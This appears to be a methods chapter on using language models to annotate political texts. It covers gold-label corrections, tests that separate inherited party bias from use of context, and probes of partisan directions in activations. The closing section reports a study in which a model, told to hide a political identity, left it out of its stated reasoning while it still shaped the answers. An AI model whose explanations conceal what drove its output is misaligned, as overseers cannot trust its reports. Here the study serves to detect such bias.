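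Even the later version doesn't show that the models misread the articles. Llama supplied both the sentiment scores and one set of ideology labels, so if it mistakes a neutral article for praise of Trump, it may also label the article right-wing. This would inflate the effect for Llama in particular. The experts may also have known which outlet published an article, while the models received only its text. A researcher who wants to reproduce the expert labels can use the same correction whatever the reason for the difference.

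### Correcting the totals with gold labels

The correction needs gold labels for a random sample of the texts. The researcher averages the model's labels over the whole collection, then adds the average difference between the gold labels and the model's labels in the sample:

corrected share = average model label, all texts + average of (gold label − model label), random sample

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Here is the calculation for the two parties at the start of this section, with gold labels for 500 statements from each.

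| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive according to the model, all 10,000 statements | 54% | 24% |
| Positive according to the model, sample of 500 | 54% | 24% |
| Positive according to the gold labels, same 500 | 40% | 40% |
| Gold minus model | −14 points | +16 points |
| Corrected share | 40% | 40% |

The correction removes the false gap, though a real sample would not match the collection this exactly. The margin of error for the corrected gap is about 4.6 points. With the 1,000 gold labels alone, it would be 6.1 points, and the researcher would need about 870 gold labels per party instead of 500 to reduce it to 4.6.

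The researcher has to make the correction separately for each party. With the parties combined, the model's average is 39% and the gold average is 40%, so the correction would add one point to each party's share, giving 55% and 25%. The gap between the parties would still be 30 points.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues also proposed in 2023, extends the idea to regressions and other analyses. As Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, set it out, the method gives every text a corrected value:

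corrected value = prediction + (1 ÷ sampling probability) × (gold label − prediction)

The second part applies only to texts in the sample. The prediction is an estimate of the gold label based on the model's output and other information about the text. In the simplest case, it is the model's label, with 1 for positive and 0 for anything else. Each of party A's statements had a 5% chance of being in the sample, so each gold label has a weight of 20. If the model labelled a sampled statement positive and the gold label disagrees, the statement's corrected value is 1 − 20 = −19. This value is meaningless for a single statement, but in the total it accounts for similar mistakes among the statements nobody checked. The model labelled 5,400 statements positive, and the sample contains 70 such mistakes, so the corrected values add up to 5,400 − 70 × 20 = 4,000, which is 40% of the 10,000 statements.

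The researcher can sample some kinds of text more heavily than others, as long as every text has a known chance of selection above zero. Checking only the statements on which the model has low confidence would break this rule and miss the errors it makes with high confidence because it relies on the party's reputation. The sample for the correction should also be separate from the one used to choose the prompt. Otherwise the chosen prompt will look slightly better on the sample than it is, and the correction will be too small. Fang and colleagues demonstrate two software packages for these methods, ppi_py and dsl.

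Neither formula includes the source of the error, so the calculation is the same whether the model exaggerates a party's record because of its pretraining data, its post-training or a badly worded prompt. A researcher can therefore get the party averages right without knowing whether the model's bias is inherited, and a successful correction is not evidence of where the bias came from.

### The price of a correction

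Uncorrected estimates look more precise than corrected ones. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) gives an example from US congressional speeches about immigrants, where the classifier was right only about two thirds of the time. The standard error of a difference in tone was 0.003 with the classifier's labels and 0.020 after correction. Much of that gap arises because the uncorrected standard error ignores the classifier's mistakes.

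Baumann and colleagues measured how this affects hypothesis tests by comparing 21 approaches. They tried three ways to choose which texts people label and three ways to use the human labels: alone, mixed with model labels, or mixed and then corrected. For approaches that used model labels, they also tried three ways to choose the model. Mixing without a correction gave false-positive rates of 30 to 38%. Design-based supervised learning, one of the corrections, lowered these rates considerably, and another, confidence-driven inference, lowered them to about the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But tests that used the corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than tests that used uncorrected mixing.

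Human labels alone did surprisingly well. With just 100 labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower on average than for any approach that used a model.

This seems to contradict the example, in which the model saved the researcher hundreds of gold labels, but the model in the example may have been more accurate. There, the variance of the gold labels is 0.24, and the variance of the differences between gold and model labels is only 0.12 to 0.13. If the model were wrong on 30% of the statements, equally often in both directions, the second variance would be 0.30, and the simple correction would be less precise than the gold labels alone. Some methods limit this loss of precision by giving a poor model less weight. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that using a model's full probabilities, rather than only its most likely label, can also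 make the correction more efficient, presumably because 51% and 99% "positive" no longer count as the same answer.

For a study of two parties, this suggests collecting the gold labels first and using them to check whether the model is accurate enough to be useful. If it isn't, researchers can still answer the question with the gold labels alone, but with a wider margin of error.

### Gold labels from coders who saw the party

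The correction moves the model's totals to what the gold coders would have reported for the whole collection, so any bias in those coders carries over to the result. Suppose the coders see the party names and react as the Austrian coders did, by about +7 points for one party and −6 for the other. They label 47% of party A's sample positive and 34% of party B's. The correction then lowers the model's positive share for party A by 7 points, to 47%, and raises its share for party B by 10 points, to 34%. The gap falls from 30 points to 13, but the true gap is zero. The margin of error does not include this remaining bias, because it covers only the chance involved in drawing the sample.

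Chew and Williams propose a second round of correction for flawed human labels. Ordinary coders label the sample, and an expert reviews a random part of it. The expert's labels correct the coders' labels, which then correct the model's. In their simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, when the coders' labels contained useful information. But the method treats the expert's labels as correct, so an expert who sees the party names can bring back the same bias.

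It is therefore safest to hide the party from whoever makes the final decision on the gold labels. The model can still see the party, because the correction removes the name's effect from the totals. Hiding the party takes more than deleting its name, because slogans and references to coalition partners can also identify it. Coders may also read a stance into an anonymous statement, as most of the Dutch and American participants did with vague ones.

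Blind gold labels are right only if the researcher wants to know what the wording itself expresses. If the question is how an informed reader understands each party's statements, correcting with these labels would remove warranted shifts along with excess ones. One compromise is to give coders the surrounding paragraphs with names removed, so they can use the document's context without relying on the party's reputation.

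Some statements have no clear answer even then. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that these corrections assume an expert can find the true label by reading the text, an assumption that fails when the text lacks the information the definition requires. "A modern and objective immigration policy" may be such a case. Egami and colleagues propose using the majority vote of a panel and adding the panel's disagreement to the margin of error.

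Nakamura and colleagues instead report a range. If 30% of a party's statements are clearly positive and 20% are ambiguous, the share of positive statements lies between 30% and 50%. If the same is true of the other party, the gap between the parties could be anywhere from −20 to +20 points. To avoid reviewing every text, they use disagreement between models as a sign of ambiguity, and correct this measure with human judgments from a random sample. Party names could distort this measure too. If every model labels the "modern and objective" sentence positive because the Greens are named as its author, the sentence will look unambiguous. The models should therefore label the texts without party names when the purpose is to find the ambiguous ones.

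## Tests that separate inherited bias from use of context

Correcting a party's totals with gold labels does not show why the model got them wrong. The model may have exaggerated what it knows about that party, or it may be too lenient with every party. A researcher with a collection of political texts can find out in four steps:

1. Decide whether the codebook allows the party's record to affect a label. If it doesn't, remove the party's name and stop here, since an instruction to ignore the name may not work.
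2. Have the model label the same texts with and without the name, in separate requests, and repeat some requests to see how many labels change by chance.
3. Use fuller documents to find out what the party meant by its ambiguous texts, and compare this with the labels.
4. If the name moved the labels too far, try an invented party with the same record. This shows whether the extra shift comes from what the model learned about the real party in training.

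No single test covers all four steps.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the party's name | How much the name changes the labels | Whether the change makes them more accurate |
| Swap in another party's name | Whether different names push the labels in different directions | Whether the push matches each party's record |
| Cross the name shown with the true author | How much of a gap between parties comes from the name and how much from the wording | Whether the name's effect is too large, unless the researcher knows the right labels |
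| Invent a party and put its platform in the prompt | How the model uses facts about a party whose name it has never seen | Whether the platform reminds the model of a real party |
| State the real party's record in the prompt | Whether correct information removes the extra shift | Why the shift persists, if it does |
| Show a longer passage | Whether the name matters less when there is more evidence | Whether the remaining effect is an error |

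### Dividing the cue effect

Suppose a model labels 50% of a party's ambiguous statements on immigration positive when it can't see the party's name, and 85% when it can. The researcher then looks up each statement in the full manifesto or the speech it came from, and finds that 70% of them were positive. The cue effect divides into two parts:

cue effect = warranted shift + excess shift

warranted shift = true share − blind share = 70 − 50 = 20 points

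excess shift = share with the name − true share = 85 − 70 = 15 points

The excess shift can also be negative. If the model had labelled 60% positive with the name, it would have underused the party's record by 10 points.

The calculation assumes that the task is to label what the party meant. If the codebook limits the task to what the wording expresses, no shift is warranted and all 35 points are excess.

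It also assumes that labels based on the fuller documents are correct. As with gold labels, the coders' own expectations about the party may affect the 70% figure, and some statements will remain unclear even in context. Suppose the documents make 80 out of 100 statements clear, and 56 of those 80 are positive. The positive share of the clear statements is again 70%, but the other 20 statements could all be positive or all negative. The true share of all 100 is therefore between 56% and 76%, and the excess shift is between 9 and 29 points.

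The formula for the excess shift does not include the blind share, so the 15 points are the model's net error when it sees the name, and the name may not be the cause. A model that labels every party's ambiguous statements 15 points too positive would give the same result. Repeating the calculation for a party with the opposite reputation helps to distinguish general leniency from exaggerated reputations. A lenient model would label both parties' statements too positively, while a model that exaggerates reputations would label one party's too positively and the other's too negatively.

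It is better to select ambiguous texts on which several blind coders disagreed than texts whose labels changed when the name appeared, because selecting on changed labels would guarantee a large cue effect. With 100 texts, the margin of error for the excess shift is between about 7 and 13 points, depending on how often the model and the documents differ on individual texts. With a 13-point margin, an excess of 15 points is barely distinguishable from zero, so a few hundred texts would be safer.

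An excess shift in the labels does not prove that the model's belief is exaggerated. The table compares three annotators who can't tell from the wording which ambiguous statements are positive.

| Annotator | Labelled positive | Excess shift | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the likelier label | 100% | 30 points | 70% |
| The model in the example | 85% | 15 points | 64% |
| Labels 70% positive at random | 70% | 0 points | 58% |

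The first annotator's belief about the party is exactly right and it has the most correct labels, but it also has the largest excess shift. It is preferable for someone who needs the best guess for each statement, but not for someone comparing parties.

Asking for a probability instead of a category avoids this conflict. An annotator with an accurate belief would then answer 70% for each statement, and the average would also be right. If the model's probabilities average 85%, its belief is too strong. A model's stated confidence can be unreliable, so it is better to use the probabilities it computes for each label, if the developer provides them.

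### The same problem in hiring

Economists face a similar difficulty when they study discrimination. An employer who offers women lower wages may dislike hiring them, which economists call taste-based discrimination. Or the employer may believe that women are less productive on average and judge individuals by that belief, which is statistical discrimination. Economists have usually assumed that such beliefs are correct. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 105 studies of discrimination from ten economics journals and found that fewer than 7% tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

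Their model shows why decisions alone do not reveal the cause. An employer sees a worker's test score and combines it with a belief about the average productivity of the worker's group:

expected productivity = (weight of belief × believed group average + weight of score × score) ÷ (sum of the weights)

The employer hires anyone whose expected productivity exceeds a certain standard. Expected productivity is a weighted average of the applicant's score and the employer's belief about the average productivity of the applicant's group. In one example, the belief has a weight of 0.5 and the score a weight of 2. The employer believes that men average 5 and sets a standard of 6 for them, so a man needs a score of 6.25, while a woman needs 6.75. The same hiring decisions would result if the employer applied the standard of 6 to women but believed that they average only 3, or if the employer believed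 that both groups average 5 but set a standard of 6.4 for women.

A researcher who knows women's true average can still mistake a false belief for prejudice. Suppose the true average is 4.5, and the employer's only problem is believing that it is 3. If the researcher assumes that the employer knows the true average, the researcher will calculate a standard of 6.3 for women and conclude that the employer is prejudiced.

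A language model's labels allow the same two explanations. A model may label a Freedom Party statement negative because it overestimates how often the party is hostile to immigrants, or because it requires stronger evidence to label any statement from that party positive. It makes little sense to say that a model dislikes a party, but the difference matters in practice. Correct information about the party's record should help with the overestimate but may not change the stricter standard.

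Bohren and colleagues propose three ways to separate the explanations. Researchers can ask evaluators for their beliefs, give them correct information, or show them more evidence of the same kind. In the example, if the employer sees the average of ten scores instead of one, the extra score women need because of a false belief falls from 0.5 to 0.05. A stricter standard still adds 0.41. An annotation study could similarly show the model ten statements from the same passage instead of one. If the party's name has almost the same effect with ten statements as with one, an exaggerated prior is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is only approximate, because neighbouring statements repeat each other and so are not independent evidence.

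The team tried the other two methods in an online experiment. In it, 589 people in the United States and India answered 50 maths questions, and 577 others acted as employers, offering wages after seeing profiles that included each worker's nationality, gender and age. They offered Americans 2.14 cents less than Indians, although Americans had answered an average of 0.65 more questions correctly (not a statistically significant difference). When asked, the employers said they expected Americans to answer 2.72 fewer questions correctly. This false belief was more than enough to explain the lower offers, which would otherwise look like prejudice against Americans.

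After the employers learned the true averages, the gap in offers fell by half, to about 1.07 cents. The team did not ask about beliefs again, so some employers may not have believed the figures, and others may have changed their offers to please the researchers.

Bohren and colleagues also warn that recorded outcomes may be biased. Police officers, for example, are more likely to record a lower speed for white drivers than for minority drivers. A party's coded record may also be biased if the coders knew whose manifesto they were reading.

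### What models believe about parties

Researchers can question models about parties directly, as the economists questioned employers. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven models how much emphasis eight Japanese and South Korean parties placed on ten policy issues. They checked the answers against the Manifesto Project, whose coders record the share of each manifesto devoted to each issue. That share measures how much a party writes about an issue, not which side it takes.

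When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time. Always naming the same party would have scored at most 22.2%. When asked to place a single party on a four-level scale of emphasis, the models were right only 22.4% of the time, while always answering "not a stated priority" would have scored 37.9%. Their answers captured some of the order of the parties but little of the distances between them.

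If the same is true of stances, it would explain how a party's name can move labels in the right direction by the wrong amount. To work out how much the name should shift a label, an annotator needs to know whether 60% or 90% of the party's ambiguous statements about immigrants are positive, not just that the party is friendlier to immigrants than its rival.

When the prompt stated the coded level for all four parties, the models placed parties correctly 95.6% of the time. Because the prompt contained the answer, this shows only that the models could read it and use the scale. It still suggests that researchers should put a party's record in the prompt instead of relying on what the model learned in training. They also need to check what the record measures. Attia and Chudziak excluded the category "Economic Goals" from their main results because it covers only general statements that fit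 no other category. A party with a detailed economic programme therefore scores low on it, but the models confidently called economic goals a core priority for such a party.

Other evidence suggests that models exaggerate party differences. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) had models place American parties on a scale from 1 to 7. The answers were partly accurate but more polarised than those of human respondents. Bohren and colleagues describe the same kind of error in people, who may conclude that most Floridians are old because Florida has more old people than other states. But models don't always exaggerate. Attia and Chudziak cite work by Caliskan and colleagues in which models rated extreme parties as more moderate than human coders did. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction for exaggeration and have to measure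 the excess shift for the parties they study.

### Crossing the displayed source with the true one

Swapping names shows only that a name affects the model's annotations. To measure how much of the ordinary difference between its annotations of two sources comes from their names, a researcher can show the model each source's texts under both names.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* to test whether models favour their own work. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, so no model could recognise its own writing style. The models then rated the sets from 1 to 7. Without labels, most gave their own sets higher average ratings, but this preference disappeared when the team accounted for the quality of each set and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same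 score.

In the second experiment, the team paired sets that a model had rated about equally and described each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Describing a set as the model's own raised its rating by 0.43 points. The set's true source changed the rating by 0.02, and its interaction with the description was −0.01, but neither effect was statistically significant.

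Comparing these ratings with the unlabelled ones showed that models with similar gaps had reached them in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 rated work 0.28 higher when it was labelled as its own, and hardly changed its rating when the work was labelled as someone else's. GPT-5.5 lowered its rating by 0.34 for work labelled as someone else's and hardly changed it for work labelled as its own. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score but lowered the feasibility score, so the models were not simply being generous to themselves.

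The true source had almost no effect because the team had matched the sets for quality. Real parties differ, which makes the design more informative for political texts. Suppose 70% of party A's ambiguous statements and 30% of party B's are positive in context, and a model gives these shares of positive labels:

| True author | Shown as party A | Shown as party B |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 85% | 20% |
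| Party B | 80% | 15% |

Changing the name moves the labels by 65 points, compared with 5 points for changing the true author. The wording therefore accounts for very little of the 70-point gap that appears when the names are correct. The fuller documents justify a gap of 40 points, so the remaining 30 points are excess.

The researcher should judge the excess only from correctly attributed statements, because a false name misleads even a model with accurate beliefs and can attach a statement to a source unlikely to have made it.

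### A party that does not exist

Replacing a real party with an invented one keeps a model from using most of what it has learned about the real party. Replacing a politician's name with an invented one has the same effect, but it removes relevant context along with the prejudice, so the prompt should supply that context.

The researcher invents a party, gives it a name without political associations, and describes its platform, including how often its past statements on immigration were positive. The model then labels the same ambiguous statements in four versions: with no party, with the invented name alone, with the invented name and the description, and with a real party's name and the same description. The description must be true of the real party, or the last version will contain false information.

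Suppose the shares of positive labels are 50%, 51%, 68% and 80%, and the fuller documents again give 70%. The invented name has almost no effect, while the platform raises the share nearly to the correct figure. The real name then adds 12 points with nothing else in the prompt changed. The model must have learned in training whatever produces those 12 points, and 10 of them take the share past the correct figure. This would be good evidence of inherited bias, though it would not show whether pretraining or post-training was responsible.

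The extra 12 points could also come partly from accurate information that the platform leaves out, such as how the party uses the word "objective", so the comparison with the documents is still necessary. If the true share were 80%, the same result would mean that the model had useful information about the real party.

The platform itself can also prompt associations, so a model that reads about wind farms and cycle paths may assume that the party welcomes immigrants, or recognise the party as the Austrian Greens. One check is to invent a party with an unusual combination of views, such as strong environmental policies and a restrictive record on immigration. If the model still labels the party's ambiguous statements on immigration positive, it is following a stereotype about green parties instead of the record in the prompt.

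The test works only if the model uses the information it receives. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 models judge whether requests to a chatbot were safe. In the multilingual part of the study, they changed the definition of "unsafe" so that more than 15% of the labels should have changed, but the models changed only about 5%. When the team called the two categories "1" and "2" and did not mention safety, the models followed the new definitions more than twice as well. Most also had no trouble applying an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. The models could follow new rules but tended not to when the rules conflicted with what they had learned about safety.

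An invented party is easier to test than a real one because the model has no prior beliefs about it to set aside. The category names could still affect the results if "positive" and "negative" have strong associations, so the researcher should repeat the test with neutral names. The researcher should also ask the model to state the invented party's record, to confirm that it has read the platform correctly.

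### Measuring how far a model follows the text

Researchers have developed general measures of how much a model relies on its prompt and how much on what it already knows. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, introduced two. For annotation, the "context" is the text and the "entity" is the party:

persuasion score = Σ p(label | text, party) × ln[p(label | text, party) ÷ p(label | party)]

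susceptibility score = average persuasion score over many texts

The first formula sums over all possible labels. A persuasion score of zero means that the text did not change the probabilities the model assigns to those labels. A low susceptibility score means that texts in general do little to change these probabilities for that party.

Du and colleagues tested the measures with questions on 122 topics, such as a country's official language, and preceded each question with a statement that was often false. The questions used both real names and names invented by GPT-4. One model, Pythia 6.9B, was significantly less susceptible for real names than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 topics with open-ended questions, and on 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for names that appeared more often with the answer in the training data, though the correlation was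 weak (−0.23). In a small annotation example, the model was less susceptible for well-known pairs of enemies than for pairs of friends, so a text describing two enemies hugging might do little to change its label.

A low susceptibility score is not in itself evidence of bias, because accurate prior knowledge can also lower the score. Suppose a reader has no expectations about one party and correctly expects another to be positive 85% of the time. The reader sees two statements, one whose wording favours "positive" by 4 to 1 and one that favours "negative" by the same ratio. If the reader applies Bayes' rule perfectly, the average persuasion score is 0.19 for the unknown party and 0.13 for the familiar one. To find a bias, a researcher has to compare the model's score with the score an accurate prior would produce.

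The persuasion score also doesn't show which way the model's answer moved. A text that moves the probability of "positive" from 50% to 85% scores 0.27, and so does one that moves it from 50% to 15%. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a targeted persuasion score, which measures whether the model moves towards a chosen answer. The simplest form of this score gives the two changes +0.35 and −0.35 when the target is "positive". An annotation study could treat the party's name as the context and the label that the fuller documents support as the target. A positive mean score would show that, on average, the name makes the model more likely to choose the supported label.

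Such scores depend on details of the prompt. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested how often pressure from a user makes small models abandon a correct answer. Replacing the standard wording with 12 alternatives lowered the average rate by 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models learn during instruction training to rely on context that is fluent and shares words with the question, without becoming more accurate. A well-written party platform could therefore influence a model more than a clumsy one with the same facts, so real and invented parties need to be described in the same style.

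### A partisan direction inside a model

Another kind of evidence comes from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Tam then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict each author's party from the activations.

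At layer 18 of 32, the probe found a single direction that separated the parties well. A randomly chosen Republican tweet scored further in the Republican direction than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time (AUC 0.945), and the parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. When asked directly for the author's party, the same model was right only 64.4% of the time.

Tam concludes that the model contains much more partisan information than its answers show. This is probably true, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. If the scores for each party follow a bell curve, the probe's results correspond to an accuracy of about 83 to 87%. The probe was also trained on labelled tweets, while the model answered without examples. The probe may also have learned the habits of individual politicians who tweet often.

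Tam next changed the activations along this direction while the model completed 150 political prompts. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right, and praised comprehensive health insurance for every American when pushed to the left. But both pushes produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. Removing the direction gave a neutral description of Bernie Sanders but a conservative criticism of Medicare for All, so the direction does not contain everything the model associates with party.

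The experiment shows that the model represents party internally and that this representation can affect what it writes. Tam calls this partisan bias, but even an unbiased annotator would need internal information that distinguishes the parties to recognise a Republican tweet or to use the Greens' record to interpret a vague sentence.

Tam did not study the model's labels, which would show whether it uses that information well. A researcher could weaken the direction and check whether the labels move closer to what the fuller documents support. In the example with shares of 50%, 70% and 85%, removing all partisan information might bring the model back to 50%. That would remove the 20 points that the record justified along with the 15 points of excess shift, leaving the labels further from the truth than before.

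### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

Researchers can't safely tell whether the party affected a label by asking the model why it chose that label, though asking would be much easier than running a test. The model may mention the party even if it did not affect the label, or discuss only the wording even if the party did affect it.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo agree or disagree with statements from the Political Compass while playing a Democrat or a Republican. When the model was told to hide its political identity, its written reasoning never mentioned that identity, but the identity still changed its answers by a similar amount or more. This shows that a model's answer can depend on party even when its explanation doesn't mention party. It does not show how often current models leave out such a cue on their own, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model and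 was told to conceal the identity.

Source labels can have the same hidden effect without such an order. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which models favored answers attributed to an expert most, answers attributed to an ordinary person next, and answers attributed to a language model least. Marioriyad and colleagues call this shortcut "unacknowledged".

A mention of the party is also hard to interpret, because the model may simply repeat the name from the prompt even if it would have chosen the same label without it. In Loi's study too, the evidence that the source mattered came from the ratings under different names, not from GPT-6 Sol's written doubts about CODEPINK.

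Explanations are more useful after a test with and without the name has shown which labels depend on it. If 100 labels change and only 30 of the explanations mention the party, a researcher who only searched the explanations for bias would miss the other 70. The 30 may still help the researcher decide what to test next. If several of them call a statement insincere because of who wrote it, the researcher can specify in the codebook whether sincerity should count, then run the comparison again.
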